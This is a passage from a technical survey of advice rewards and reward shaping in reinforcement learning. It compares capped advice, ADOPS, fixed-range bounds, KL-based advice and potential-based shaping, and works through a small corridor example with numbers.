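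At the start of learning, the values may be badly wrong. If all Q-values start at zero and the task gives a reward only at the goal, the upper cap also starts at zero. A recommendation in state A then earns nothing until the value of the goal has spread back to A. The advice reward therefore can't lead the agent to its first success, although one of the main reasons for adding it was to speed up learning. Papudesi and colleagues also helped their robot by letting a user's command drive it directly for a while, and the robot learned from what happened. Papudesi and Huber say that advice generally speeds up learning, but they leave the calculation of the speed-up to the thesis.

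### The last step and random outcomes

The rising-value argument depends on how the goal is valued. In the corridor, G is a state worth 100, so the cap on the step from C to G is 10. Many programs instead give the reward of 100 for the move into G and give G itself a value of zero. The cap on that move is then 0.1 × 100 − 100 = −90, and a recommendation to take the last step becomes a large penalty. The step that ends the episode has to be exempt from the cap, which is safe because the agent can't come back from it. Papudesi and Huber's formula has no such exemption, but they describe the task reward as belonging to goal states, so they may have valued the goal as the corridor does.

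The only randomness the algorithm allows is that an action may fail and leave the agent in place. The argument still holds, because the value rises each time an action succeeds, and if every action has some chance of success, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

Some actions can send the agent backwards. Suppose going forward from B leads to C with probability 0.8 and to A with probability 0.2. The same algebra then shows only that Q(s, a) is less than the *expected* value of the next state. The value can fall on some steps and the agent can return to A, so it is unclear whether a rise on average is enough.

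In a finite world, the agent is certain to reach the goal. If it had some chance of never getting there, it could end up confined to a set of other states. From the highest-value state in this set, the agent could not move to a state worth more, so the expected value could not rise, which contradicts the cap.

*Drift Analysis* (Lengler, 2017) states and proves the additive drift theorem, which also limits how long the agent takes to reach the goal. If some measure of distance to the goal is never negative, is zero at the goal, and falls by at least δ per step on average from everywhere else, then the expected number of steps is at most the starting distance divided by δ. This is because each step before arrival reduces the expected distance by at least δ, and the total reduction can't be more than the starting distance.

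For the corridor, the distance can be 100 minus the state's value. With the unreliable step at B and no advice, A has a value of 69.6, so the starting distance is 30.4. The smallest expected gain is 7.7, on the step from A to B. The theorem gives an upper limit of 3.9 on the average number of moves, close to the true average of 3.5.

The limit on the number of moves becomes much weaker when the advice reward is near its cap. In the original corridor, a bonus of 8 on the step from A to B raises the value of A to 80.9, only 0.1 below the value of B. The theorem then allows 191 moves, although the agent needs three. In a world with infinitely many states, the gains could shrink toward zero, so no single δ would work for all of them.

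Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove two related results using a function that measures how far the agent is from a target. If every available action either reaches the target or lowers the function by at least a fixed amount, the agent arrives within a known number of steps. If outcomes are random and the function has an upper limit, the agent arrives with probability 1 as long as every step has at least a fixed positive chance of lowering the function by that amount. Papudesi and Huber's caps meet this second, weaker condition in a finite world, because the expected value can rise only if at least one possible next state is worth more.

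Perkins and Barto prove a stronger guarantee than the caps provide. They choose the function in advance, from what they know about the problem, and restrict the agent to actions that satisfy the condition, so their guarantee holds while the agent is still learning, even if it picks among those actions at random. The guarantee from the caps depends on the learned values and covers only the actions that are best according to those values.

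### Tasks that require a loop

Papudesi and Huber separated the two rewards partly so that a patrol robot could keep circling its building, but their upper cap suits this case poorly. Suppose the task pays 1 for every move around a circuit. At γ = 0.9, each position on the circuit is worth 10, so the cap on each move is 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, and the advisor can't add a positive reward to any move on the circuit.

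A bonus for leaving the circuit and rejoining it on the next move would not change the robot's route either, because the cap keeps the value of leaving below 10, the value of staying.

If the task gives a reward only once per lap, the cap on the rewarded move becomes negative. With four rooms and a reward of 10 for completing the circuit, the cap on the last move is about −7.1. The program multiplies this cap by a positive weight, so one point of positive bias initially gives a penalty of about 3.5 for the move that earns the task reward. The problem arises because the cap requires the value to rise on every step, which is impossible in a loop.

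### Long detours

Where the caps guarantee arrival, they don't limit how long the agent takes, though they can still prevent some detours. In the corridor with a side room D between B and C, D is two steps from the goal and worth 81, the same as B. The cap keeps the value of the step from B to D below 81, the value of the direct route, so a bonus on that step alone can never make the agent take the detour.

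Recommendations can still make the agent go through D, because they also penalise the alternatives. Each recommendation of D lowers the value of moving directly from B to C by 0.1. After seven recommendations, the detour is worth 80.4 and the direct move 80.3, so the agent takes the detour.

The advisor can cause much longer detours within the caps by rewarding every step. With twenty rooms in a row instead of one, the bonus of 80 for entering the first room would be far above the cap, but the advisor could give 8.5 for each of the 21 steps from B through the rooms to C. Every bonus would then be below its cap, and the detour would be worth 85.5, compared with 81 for the direct route. The agent would take the detour and lose nearly 88 per cent of its task return, as it did with the bonus of 80. A bonus of 8.5 per step works for a row of any length, so even with the caps, the loss can come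 arbitrarily close to the whole task return.

### Navigation and robot trials

Papudesi and Huber tested the method in a simulated building of 100 by 100 cells. The agent moved between marked locations, called via-points, and a motion controller worked out the path from one to the next. After one recommendation changed the agent's route, the advisor gave a second, to go back the way the agent had just come. The two recommendations formed a loop between two via-points, but the agent took a route that still led to the target.

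It isn't clear how much of the first change came from the bonus. As with the side room, a bonus on one step could not have made the new route the better choice if that route was even one move longer than the original. The penalties on the other actions could have done so, especially if the reward at the goal was small. Papudesi and Huber also say that bad advice is eventually ignored because its effects diminish over time, but in their algorithm, only later recommendations of other actions reduce an old bias.

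Papudesi and colleagues repeated the loop test on a Pioneer 2, a small wheeled robot. A user told the robot to go back and forth between two via-points. It did so until the commands stopped, then went back to its original route to the target. Their graphs show the advice reward growing and changing the robot's behaviour until the reward reached the cap. The Q-values then returned to their original order. The caps apply to what the robot learns, and do not stop a user from keeping it in a loop with repeated commands.

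The same group also worked with Astro, a walking robot dog. In Papudesi and colleagues' trial, a user steered Astro with a joystick when it came too close to a wall or corner, and discouraged it from heading for a badly placed via-point. Astro learned which via-points to visit and whether to walk between them in a straight line or a curve. In *User-Guided Reinforcement Learning of Robot Assistive Tasks for an Intelligent Environment*, by Wang, Huber and colleagues, Astro also walked to a pink basket of medicine, picked it up with its head and carried it back to the patient.

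These trials demonstrate that the method can run on real robots. The papers include routes, photographs and graphs of how the rewards and values changed, but no success rates, completion times or comparisons with an agent that had no caps. Wang and colleagues say that Astro moved more efficiently when it repeated the task, but give no figure. Only the loop tests were hard tests of the caps, and each involved a single loop between two via-points.

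### Correcting only the advice that changes a choice

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ADOPS, a method that also sets its limits for each state and action but aims for policy invariance. ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the task value and the value of the extra reward. If the extra reward would make an action that is worse for the task look at least as good as the best one, ADOPS lowers the extra reward until the action is slightly worse again. If several actions are equally good for the task, it raises the extra reward where necessary to keep them equal.

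Suppose the advisor in the corridor gives a bonus of 20 for the step from A to B. With exact values, ADOPS does not change this bonus, because the step is already the best one for the task. The step from B back to A has a task value of 65.61, and it lets the agent collect the bonus afterward, which adds 0.9 × 20 = 18. The total is 83.61, compared with 81 for going forward, so ADOPS adds a penalty of slightly more than 2.61 to the step back. The agent keeps the full bonus of 20 on its way to the goal, whereas Papudesi and Huber's method would reduce it to less than 8.1.

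This calculation uses the optimal values, which a learner doesn't have, so the practical version of ADOPS uses the values of the agent's current policy. Its proof first assumes these values are exact. It also assumes that the learner never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that is preferable under any mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues extend the result to estimated values by assuming the estimates converge.

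Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. A program gave the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Because value estimates are poor early in training, one variant introduced the corrections gradually, from zero at the start to full strength at the end. Over 20 runs, this variant scored significantly higher than the uncorrected exploration reward (p = 0.038). The basic version also did better on average, but Forbes and colleagues do not report a significant difference.

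Like any method that achieves policy invariance, ADOPS would let a user send the robot behind the cubicle only if that route was already one of the best for the task.

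## One cap for the whole task

Papudesi and Huber's caps and the ADOPS corrections both depend on learned values. A simpler method is to choose one range in advance, such as 0 to 1, and keep every advice reward inside it. A program can enforce this range without knowing any values, but it is hard to choose a range narrow enough to protect the task.

### How much task return the agent can lose

Let *L* be the width of the range. Advice between 0 and 1 has L = 1, and advice between −1 and 1 has L = 2. On any single step, two policies can differ in advice reward by at most *L*, so over all steps they can differ by at most

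L + γL + γ²L + … = L / (1 − γ)

The best policy for the composite reward earns at least as much composite reward as the best policy for the task. If its task return is lower, its advice reward must be higher by at least the same amount. This extra advice reward is at most L/(1 − γ), so the value loss is also at most L/(1 − γ). The bound holds from every starting state, even when actions have random outcomes.

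If the task can end, the range must include zero, because the advisor's rewards stop when the task ends. Suppose the advisor gives a reward of exactly 20 at every step. In a task that never ends, this adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the corridor, the rewards stop at G, so an agent in B gets 200 by circling forever and only 119 by going to the goal. The range must therefore run from 0 to 20, which gives L = 20.

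At γ = 0.9, the value loss is at most 10L. If L is below 7.29, the loss is less than 72.9, the lowest state value in the corridor, so the agent reaches G from every state. The bound also limits the value lost to long detours, which the caps for each state and action don't. With L = 2, the agent loses at most 20, however many side rooms the corridor has.

An older version of this bound covers errors in the agent's value estimates. Suppose each estimated state value is within ε of the true value, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that the agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The errors can overrate a worse action and underrate the best one by at most γε each, so the agent loses at most 2γε with each wrong choice, and it may make one at every step. Singh and Yee credited Dimitri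 Bertsekas with a slightly looser bound from 1987.

Singh and Yee also showed that when rewards are wrong by up to α, the loss is at most (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ), where ε bounds the error in the state values. Advice between −α and α is an error of this kind relative to the task reward. It can shift the state values by up to α/(1 − γ), and substituting that for ε gives a bound of 2α/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, this is ten times the direct bound, which is 2α/(1 − γ) because L = 2α. The direct bound is tighter because it uses the optimality of the agent's policy for the composite reward.

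An agent can fail the task and still lose little value. Singh and Yee pointed out that with a low discount factor, reaching the goal may be worth only slightly more than never reaching it. At γ = 0.1, state A in the corridor is worth 0.1, so an agent that starts there and never reaches the goal loses only 0.1.

### When the optimal policy stays the same

A narrow enough range leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose each advice reward lies between −x and y, so that L = x + y. Whatever the agent does after its first action, the advice lowers its return by at most x/(1 − γ) or raises it by at most y/(1 − γ). The same limits apply to the value of every action. In the worst case, the best action loses x/(1 − γ) and its closest competitor gains y/(1 − γ), so the gap between them shrinks by L/(1 − γ). The best action therefore stays best in every state if

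L < (1 − γ) · smallest action gap

In the original corridor, where A offers only one action, the gap is 81 − 65.61 = 15.39 in B and 90 − 72.9 = 17.1 in C. The smaller gap sets the limit, so *L* must stay below 1.54. Papudesi and Huber's method allows a bonus of up to 8.1 on the step from A to B, and a bonus on that step alone creates a loop only if it exceeds 17.1.

A cap that ignores location applies in every state, so it has to be safe in the state where the best action has the smallest lead. If the agent can also wait in A, the smallest lead falls to 7.29 and the cap to 0.73, even for the step from C to G. The cap must also be safe for every combination of bonuses and penalties within the range, whereas the figure of 17.1 assumes that the advisor rewards a single step. It also protects more than Papudesi and Huber's caps, which allow the agent to change its route as long as it reaches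 the goal.

Even so, 1.54 is stricter than the original corridor requires. The most harmful advice in that corridor rewards moves in both directions between A and B, and it changes the optimal policy only when the advice reward is above 8.1. For an agent that turns back in B, the proof counts both 65.61 from the goal and the maximum advice reward on every step forever. The agent can't get both, because it would have to stay away from the goal to keep collecting advice rewards.

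Comparing whole policies instead of single actions avoids some of this double counting. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) includes a general form of the argument. If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, its loss is either zero or at least the gap between the best and next-best returns, so a loss bound smaller than that gap forces the loss to zero. In the corridor, a policy with one fixed action per state either goes straight from A to G, for a return of 72.9, or never arrives, for a return of 0. Any *L* below 7.29 therefore keeps the agent on the direct route.

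This improvement depends on the task. With the side room D, a fixed policy can take the detour and still arrive, so the two best policies from B differ by only 8.1, the same as the action gap. The set of policies must also be finite. If the agent may choose at random, it can mix a tiny amount of a bad policy into a good one, making the difference in return arbitrarily small.

Some tasks need a limit as strict as the action-gap condition. Suppose a robot must choose one of two buildings and patrol it forever, earning 10 per move in one and 9 in the other. At γ = 0.9, the choices are worth 100 and 90, so the condition requires *L* to be below 1. A bonus of 1 for every move in the second building would make the two choices equal. Any weaker condition that uses only the action gap and the discount factor would therefore be unsafe for some tasks.

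High discount factors make the cap very small. At γ = 0.99, the smallest gap in the corridor is 1.95, and the condition multiplies it by 0.01, so the cap is about 0.02. This is one fiftieth of Papudesi and Huber's cap on the step from A to B.

### Advice that changes during learning

The proofs so far assume that the advisor always gives the same reward for the same action in the same state. People don't, as the trainers who cut back on praise showed. A result in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) covers this case. It concerns an attacker who sees everything the agent has learned and can raise or lower each reward by up to a fixed amount.

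They proved that if this amount is less than half of (1 − γ) times the smallest action gap, Q-learning eventually settles on the original optimal policy. In the corridor, this allows a change of up to 0.77 in either direction, which is a range of width 1.54, so the limit is the same as before. The learned values may never converge if the attacker keeps changing the rewards, but after some point they stay close enough to the true values that the best action still has the highest learned value.

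The result requires a table of values, continued visits to every state and action, suitable learning rates and a single optimal policy. It doesn't limit how long the agent takes to settle on a policy, so an advisor who stays within the cap may still slow learning.

### IncentRL

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, apply the same bounds to advice in the form of a preferred outcome. The designer specifies a probability distribution *q* over outcomes, and each action has its own distribution *p*. The composite reward is

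task reward − β · Σ p(o) · log(p(o) / q(o))

The sum over the possible outcomes *o* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when *p* and *q* are the same and grows as *p* gives more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under *q*. The weight β sets the strength of the advice.

If an action can produce an outcome to which *q* gives zero probability, the penalty is infinite and no cap holds. Wu and colleagues therefore require *q* to give every outcome at least some minimum probability *m*. The penalty before weighting is then at most ln(1/*m*). With *m* = 0.001, it is at most 6.91, so L = 6.91β.

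They prove three propositions, and they describe the proofs as standard:

1. The value loss is at most β times the difference in accumulated penalties between the best task policy and the best composite policy. This difference is never more than the largest penalty divided by 1 − γ, so the general bound follows.
2. If every state has a single best action and β times the largest penalty, divided by 1 − γ, is below the smallest action gap, the optimal policy stays the same.
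3. As β grows without limit, the agent puts the lowest accumulated penalty first and uses the task reward only to choose among policies that achieve it.

The third result covers advice that is too strong. The agent still looks ahead in this case. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one action brings a penalty of 1 on every step after the current one, while another brings a single penalty of 1 immediately. At γ = 0.9, the accumulated penalties are 9 and 1, so even an agent that considers only penalties chooses the second action.

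In a one-step example, one action earns a task reward of 1 but has a penalty of log 4, about 1.39, multiplied by the weight β. The other action has no reward and no penalty. The first action is worth 1 − 1.39β, so the agent prefers it until β reaches about 0.72. Above that threshold, the agent follows the advice and gives up the whole task reward. The second proposition gives the same threshold for an action gap of 1 and a discount factor of 0.

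The second proposition fails when optimal actions tie. In another of their examples, two actions each earn a task reward of 1 but have unweighted penalties of 0.29 and 1.39. Any positive weight makes the second action suboptimal. The agent still earns 1 by taking the first action, so it loses no task return, but the set of optimal policies has changed.

The action-gap argument still helps here if the gap is measured to the best action that is strictly worse for the task. Advice kept below the resulting limit can affect which tied action the agent takes, but can't make it take a worse one. Another option is to remove the ties, as Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) do in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* by adding a small random amount to every reward. But this produces small gaps, so a cap based on them would leave very little room for advice.

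### The scale of the task reward

A weight or a cap is meaningful only relative to the scale of the task reward. If the goal in the corridor is worth 1 instead of 100, the smallest gap is 0.1539 and *L* must stay below 0.0154. A bonus of 1 on the step from A to B is harmless when the goal is worth 100, but when the goal is worth 1, it is almost six times the smallest bonus that creates a loop.

Wu and colleagues also point out that β = 1 doesn't represent an even balance between task and advice, because multiplying both the task reward and the weight by 10 leaves the best policies unchanged. The safe weight also depends on the preferred distribution. Lowering the minimum probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the largest possible penalty and halves the safe weight.

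Zhang and colleagues suggest designing the task reward to have large action gaps, so that small changes to the reward do less harm. For example, if the agent in the corridor gets a penalty of 5 for every move, turning back reduces its total reward by more, and the smallest gap rises from 15.39 to about 23.1. The cap on *L* rises from 1.54 to 2.31, and the optimal route stays the same.

### The DoorKey test

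Wu and colleagues tested the penalty in DoorKey-8x8, a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and failure earns 0. The advice came from a formula that turns the agent's straight-line distance to the goal into a penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 2.76 at the goal and approaches 6.91 as the distance grows.

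They trained three agents with a penalty weight of 0.01 and three without the penalty, for two million steps each. At the end of training, the agents with the penalty succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes on average, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. The agents with the penalty also had shorter episodes, with a mean of 29 steps against 75.

Wu and colleagues call this comparison descriptive. They report no results for individual agents, so it is unclear how much luck was involved. An average of 90.5 per cent could come from three similar agents, or from two at 98 per cent and one at 75.5. The records also don't show which version of the code produced the results, or whether the average episode length includes failed episodes. The only alternative tested was no advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the KL formula from that of a simple distance penalty or a fixed penalty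 per step.

The discount factor is also missing from the records, but no discount factor would make the loss bound useful here. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.069 per step, so the bound is 0.069/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 6.9, although no episode can earn a task reward above 1. A lower discount factor reduces both the bound and the value of a distant goal. For an agent that needs 29 steps, the bound is always more than five times the discounted value of reaching the goal, so it can't rule out an agent that never finishes.

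The form of the penalty is more informative than its size. Every step is penalized and none earns a bonus, so the agent can't accumulate reward from the advice by repeating a loop of steps. An episode ends only at the goal or at the time limit, so the agent can't escape the penalty by failing early. With a limit of 640 steps, which Wu and colleagues plan to use in their next study, an extra step would reduce the task reward by only 0.0014. The penalty for that step is at least 0.028, about 20 times as much, so it gives the agent a much stronger reason to finish quickly, which alone might explain the better results.

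The distance part of the penalty could also discourage the agent from fetching the key. The agent may have to walk away from the goal to get it, and an agent with a low discount factor might prefer to stay close to the goal, on the wrong side of the wall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance can conflict with necessary detours. In their next study, they will compare the KL penalty with a plain distance penalty, a fixed penalty per step and three other versions of the reward, using ten new training runs for each.

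### Finding a safe cap

To set the cap, a designer needs to know the smallest action gap, or at least a number that it can't fall below. In simple tasks, such a number is available. Suppose moves have certain outcomes, the only reward is *R* at the goal, and the agent can reach the goal from every state within *D* steps. A wrong move then delays arrival by at least one step. That costs at least (1 − γ) times the value of the state, which is at least γᴰR. The agent therefore stays on a shortest route if

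L < (1 − γ)² · γᴰ · R

In the corridor, where D = 3, this gives 0.73, the same cap as when the agent can wait in A. But for a corridor 100 moves long with a goal worth 100, it gives less than 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.004 at γ = 0.99. A single cap leaves the least room for advice in long tasks with rare rewards, where advice could help the most.

In tasks with random outcomes or several kinds of reward, even this estimate may not be available, so the designer would have to work from learned values. Singh and Yee note that computing the exact error in these values requires already knowing the optimal values. They credit Evan Porteus with a bound on the error. If one full round of updates changes no value by more than δ, every value is within δ/(1 − γ) of its optimal value.

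The same holds for action values, so an estimated gap can be wrong by up to twice that amount. If the agent in the corridor estimates its smallest gap at 15.39, the true gap is guaranteed to be above zero only once δ is below 0.77. By then the agent's estimates also identify the best action in every state, because a guaranteed gap between two actions shows which is better. A designer who waits for this guarantee can set the cap only after the agent has solved the task.

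The alternative is to try different weights and see which works. Wu and colleagues describe a search that trains new agents with a range of weights, then focuses the next round on the most successful ones. Over four rounds, the average weight tried fell from about 0.106 to 0.017. Under the default settings of their public code, a full search would take 306 million training steps, compared with two million for a single agent. A weight found this way may work well, but it has no guarantee unless the designer also knows the action gap.

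## Advice paid as a change in potential

Capping the advice reward safely requires values or action gaps that a designer rarely knows in advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, restrict the form of the advice reward instead of its size. The advisor assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. At each step, the agent receives the discounted change in potential:

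advice reward(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the advisor in the corridor sets the potential at 0 in A, 20 in B and 40 in C. G has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there.

| Step | Calculation | Advice reward |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 × 20 − 0 | 18 |
| B → A | 0.9 × 0 − 20 | −20 |
| B → C | 0.9 × 40 − 20 | 16 |
| C → B | 0.9 × 20 − 40 | −22 |
| C → G | 0.9 × 0 − 40 | −40 |

On its own, a bonus of 18 for the step from A to B would make the agent circle, since the threshold is 17.1. Here the agent also gets a penalty of 20 for going back to A. The penalty comes one step later, so its value at the start of the lap is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which cancels the bonus.

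### Why circling gains nothing

Over a route from s₀ to s_N, the discounted advice rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero if the route ends at G, because Φ(G) is zero, and shrinks to zero if the route never ends and the potentials are bounded. Either way, an agent that starts in s₀ receives −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever it does.

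Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a single lap doesn't always earn zero. If the potential of A is −10 instead of 0, the step from A to B earns 28 and the step back earns −29, so a lap from A earns 28 − 0.9 × 29 = 1.9. Repeating the lap forever earns 10. But going straight to G also earns 10 in advice rewards, so the agent has no reason to prefer the loop.

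When γ = 1, the advice rewards sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) treats potential-based advice as the counterpart of a gradient in vector calculus. The potential is like height on a hillside, where a walker who returns to the starting point has no net change in height, whichever path they took.

Klassen gives an example without discounting, in which every move has a reward of −1. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, it can gain 1 by stepping forward and back. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, stepping back subtracts an extra 3, and the agent loses 2 over the same two moves.

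### The theorem and its converse

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward never changes the set of optimal policies, in any environment. The short proof in Klassen's slides subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation. With γΦ(s′) added and subtracted on the right, the equation becomes

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))]

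This is the Bellman equation for the composite reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the value of the action. The advice therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. In B, the value of going forward falls from 81 to 61 and the value of going back falls from 65.61 to 45.61, which leaves the gap between them at 15.39.

This result holds however large the potentials are. If the advisor multiplied them all by 1,000, the step from A to B would earn 18,000 and the optimal policy would still go straight to G. By comparison, a single cap that protects the optimal policy in this corridor must keep all advice within a range of 1.54. The advisor also doesn't need to know the task reward or the transition probabilities.

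Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, including imperfect ones. An agent that falls 5 short of the best composite return therefore also falls 5 short of the best task return. This is useful in practice because learners often stop before they find an optimal policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not a change in potential can lead to suboptimal policies, unless it only rescales the task reward by a positive factor. For example, suppose the advisor pays 1 for the step from A to B and nothing for any other step. No potential can produce these rewards. With Φ(G) = 0, a reward of zero for C → G requires Φ(C) = 0. The zero for B → C then requires Φ(B) = 0, and the zero for B → A requires Φ(A) = 0. But then the step from A to B would also earn zero.

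This bonus of 1 is harmless when the goal is worth 100. If the goal were worth only 5, any bonus above 0.86, including this one, would make the agent circle instead of finishing.

The converse concerns advice that must be safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about a particular task can safely use other forms. In the corridor, for example, advice within a range of 1.54 preserves the optimal policy even if it doesn't come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

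### The final state

In a task that ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and it can differ between routes. Grześ (2017) shows how this can change the optimal policy in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, an agent chooses between two goals that end the episode. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a potential of 0, so it gets 1,000γ from the first goal and 100 + 10γ from the second. It chooses the first goal, which has no task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

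Problems can also arise with a single goal. In the corridor, any potential at G is in effect added to the goal's value of 100. If Φ(G) were −150, reaching the goal would be worth −50, and the agent would do better to circle forever.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no advice reward for the last step. He later found that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the goals can have different potentials. He instead sets the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode, so the advice reward for the step from C to G is −40 in the table. That penalty cancels the bonuses for the first two steps: 18 + 0.9 × 16 − 0.81 × 40 = 0.

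The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the program stops the episode after four moves and C has a potential of 120. An agent that starts in A can reach G and receive 72.9, or it can go to C, back to B and to C again as time runs out. If C keeps its potential at the end, the second route gives the agent 0.9⁴ × 120 = 78.7. To prevent this, the program must treat the potential of C as zero when the episode stops there, but C can keep its normal potential at other times.

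Bahrpeyma notes that learning alone won't necessarily set the potentials of final states to zero, so a program that learns its potentials needs an explicit rule for those states.

### Potentials and learning speed

The theorem compares optimal policies and doesn't guarantee how quickly an agent finds one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a Q-learning agent with a table of values, potential-based advice has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the agent's starting estimates and giving no advice reward.

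For example, one agent starts with all its estimates at zero. On its first move from A to B, it receives an advice reward of 18, so its old and new estimates differ by 18. A second agent receives no advice but starts with estimates of 0 in A, 20 in B and 40 in C. On the same move, its new estimate is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the difference is again 18. Wiewiora proved that every later update also matches if both agents have the same experiences.

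The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore behave the same way if their choices depend only on differences between estimates. This is true of an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and of one that does so except for occasional random moves. Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a table of values should simply write the potentials into it.

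In this setting, potential-based advice is an initial guess that experience can correct, much like the advice that Maclin and Shavlik inserted into a network. A good guess can help a great deal. If the potential of every state before the goal equals its task value (72.9 for A, 81 for B and 90 for C), the composite value of each of these states is zero. The advice reward is then zero for going forward from A or B, −15.39 for going back from B and −17.1 for going back from C. These penalties equal the action gaps, so the agent finds out immediately how much value each mistake loses, but an advisor that can supply these potentials has already solved the task.

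Ng and colleagues tested rougher estimates. In one grid, the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of -1 and went in a random direction 20 per cent of the time. They estimated that each move would bring the agent about 0.8 cells closer to the goal, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that amount. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials like these substantially reduced learning time.

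A bad guess can slow the agent down or trap it. Suppose an advisor gives C a potential of −50 and every other state 0. The agent visits C once and happens to step back to B. Its estimate for moving from B to C is now lower than its estimate for moving from B to A. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will go back and forth between A and B forever, even though the optimal policy is unchanged. Occasional random moves would eventually correct this.

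Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach its first goal. When the estimates are high enough and actions are deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. Adding a constant to all the potentials can therefore affect learning, although it doesn't change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found such a shift improved results for agents with neural networks, where Wiewiora's proof doesn't apply.

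Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, try to explain when extra rewards help by analysing the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives useful information about it. According to Bahrpeyma, they show that with a short horizon, learning time can depend on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task. He also cites work by Gupta and colleagues (2022) showing that certain extra rewards can reduce the experience an agent needs. These results depend on the particular rewards and learning methods, and don't show that potential-based advice helps in general.

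### Potentials for actions

A potential for each state can tell the agent which places are promising, but an advisor often wants to recommend an action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore let the potential depend on both. In the version that looks ahead to the agent's next action, a′, the advice reward is

γ · Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. To find the best action for the task, the agent therefore has to choose the one with the highest composite value plus Φ(s, a).

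Without this correction, good advice can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose the advisor recommends going forward from B by giving that action a potential of 20 and every other action a potential of 0. The composite value of going forward is 81 − 20 = 61, while the value of going back is still 65.61. An agent that compares only these numbers will turn back. Adding the potential restores the value of going forward to 81.

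The correction also explains how the advice works. While all the learned values are still zero, the added potential makes the agent choose the recommended action. The agent then receives a penalty of 20 each time it takes that action. As it learns this, its estimate of the action's value falls by 20, which cancels the added potential and leaves only the task value.

### Potentials that change during learning

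Many advisors change their minds as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The advice reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters:

γ · Φₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent then gains a potential on entering a state and loses the same potential on leaving it. The potentials in between still cancel, and the total is minus the starting potential. The changes can come from many sources, including a person's feedback or a trained model. According to Bahrpeyma, a continuing task needs bounded potentials, and a task that ends needs a final potential, usually zero, that doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

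The theorem is less helpful when the potential depends on the agent's learned values or current policy, because the cancellation then holds only for a larger process whose states include everything that determines the potential. Bahrpeyma warns that this doesn't establish policy invariance in the original environment. Adamczyk and colleagues' bootstrapped shaping, for example, uses current value estimates as potentials, so it needs a separate proof of convergence.

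Many learners save old moves and learn from them again later, which creates another difficulty. Suppose the potential of B rises from 20 to 30 after the agent has saved a lap from A to B and back. If the program updates only the potential of the state that the agent enters, the first step now earns 27, while the step back still loses 20, or 18 after discounting. The lap appears to earn 27 − 18 = 9, although the agent gained nothing when it made these moves. Updating both potentials in every saved move removes this error. But the agent then faces a slightly different reward after each update, and the theorem doesn't show that its learning will settle.

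### Turning any reward into a potential

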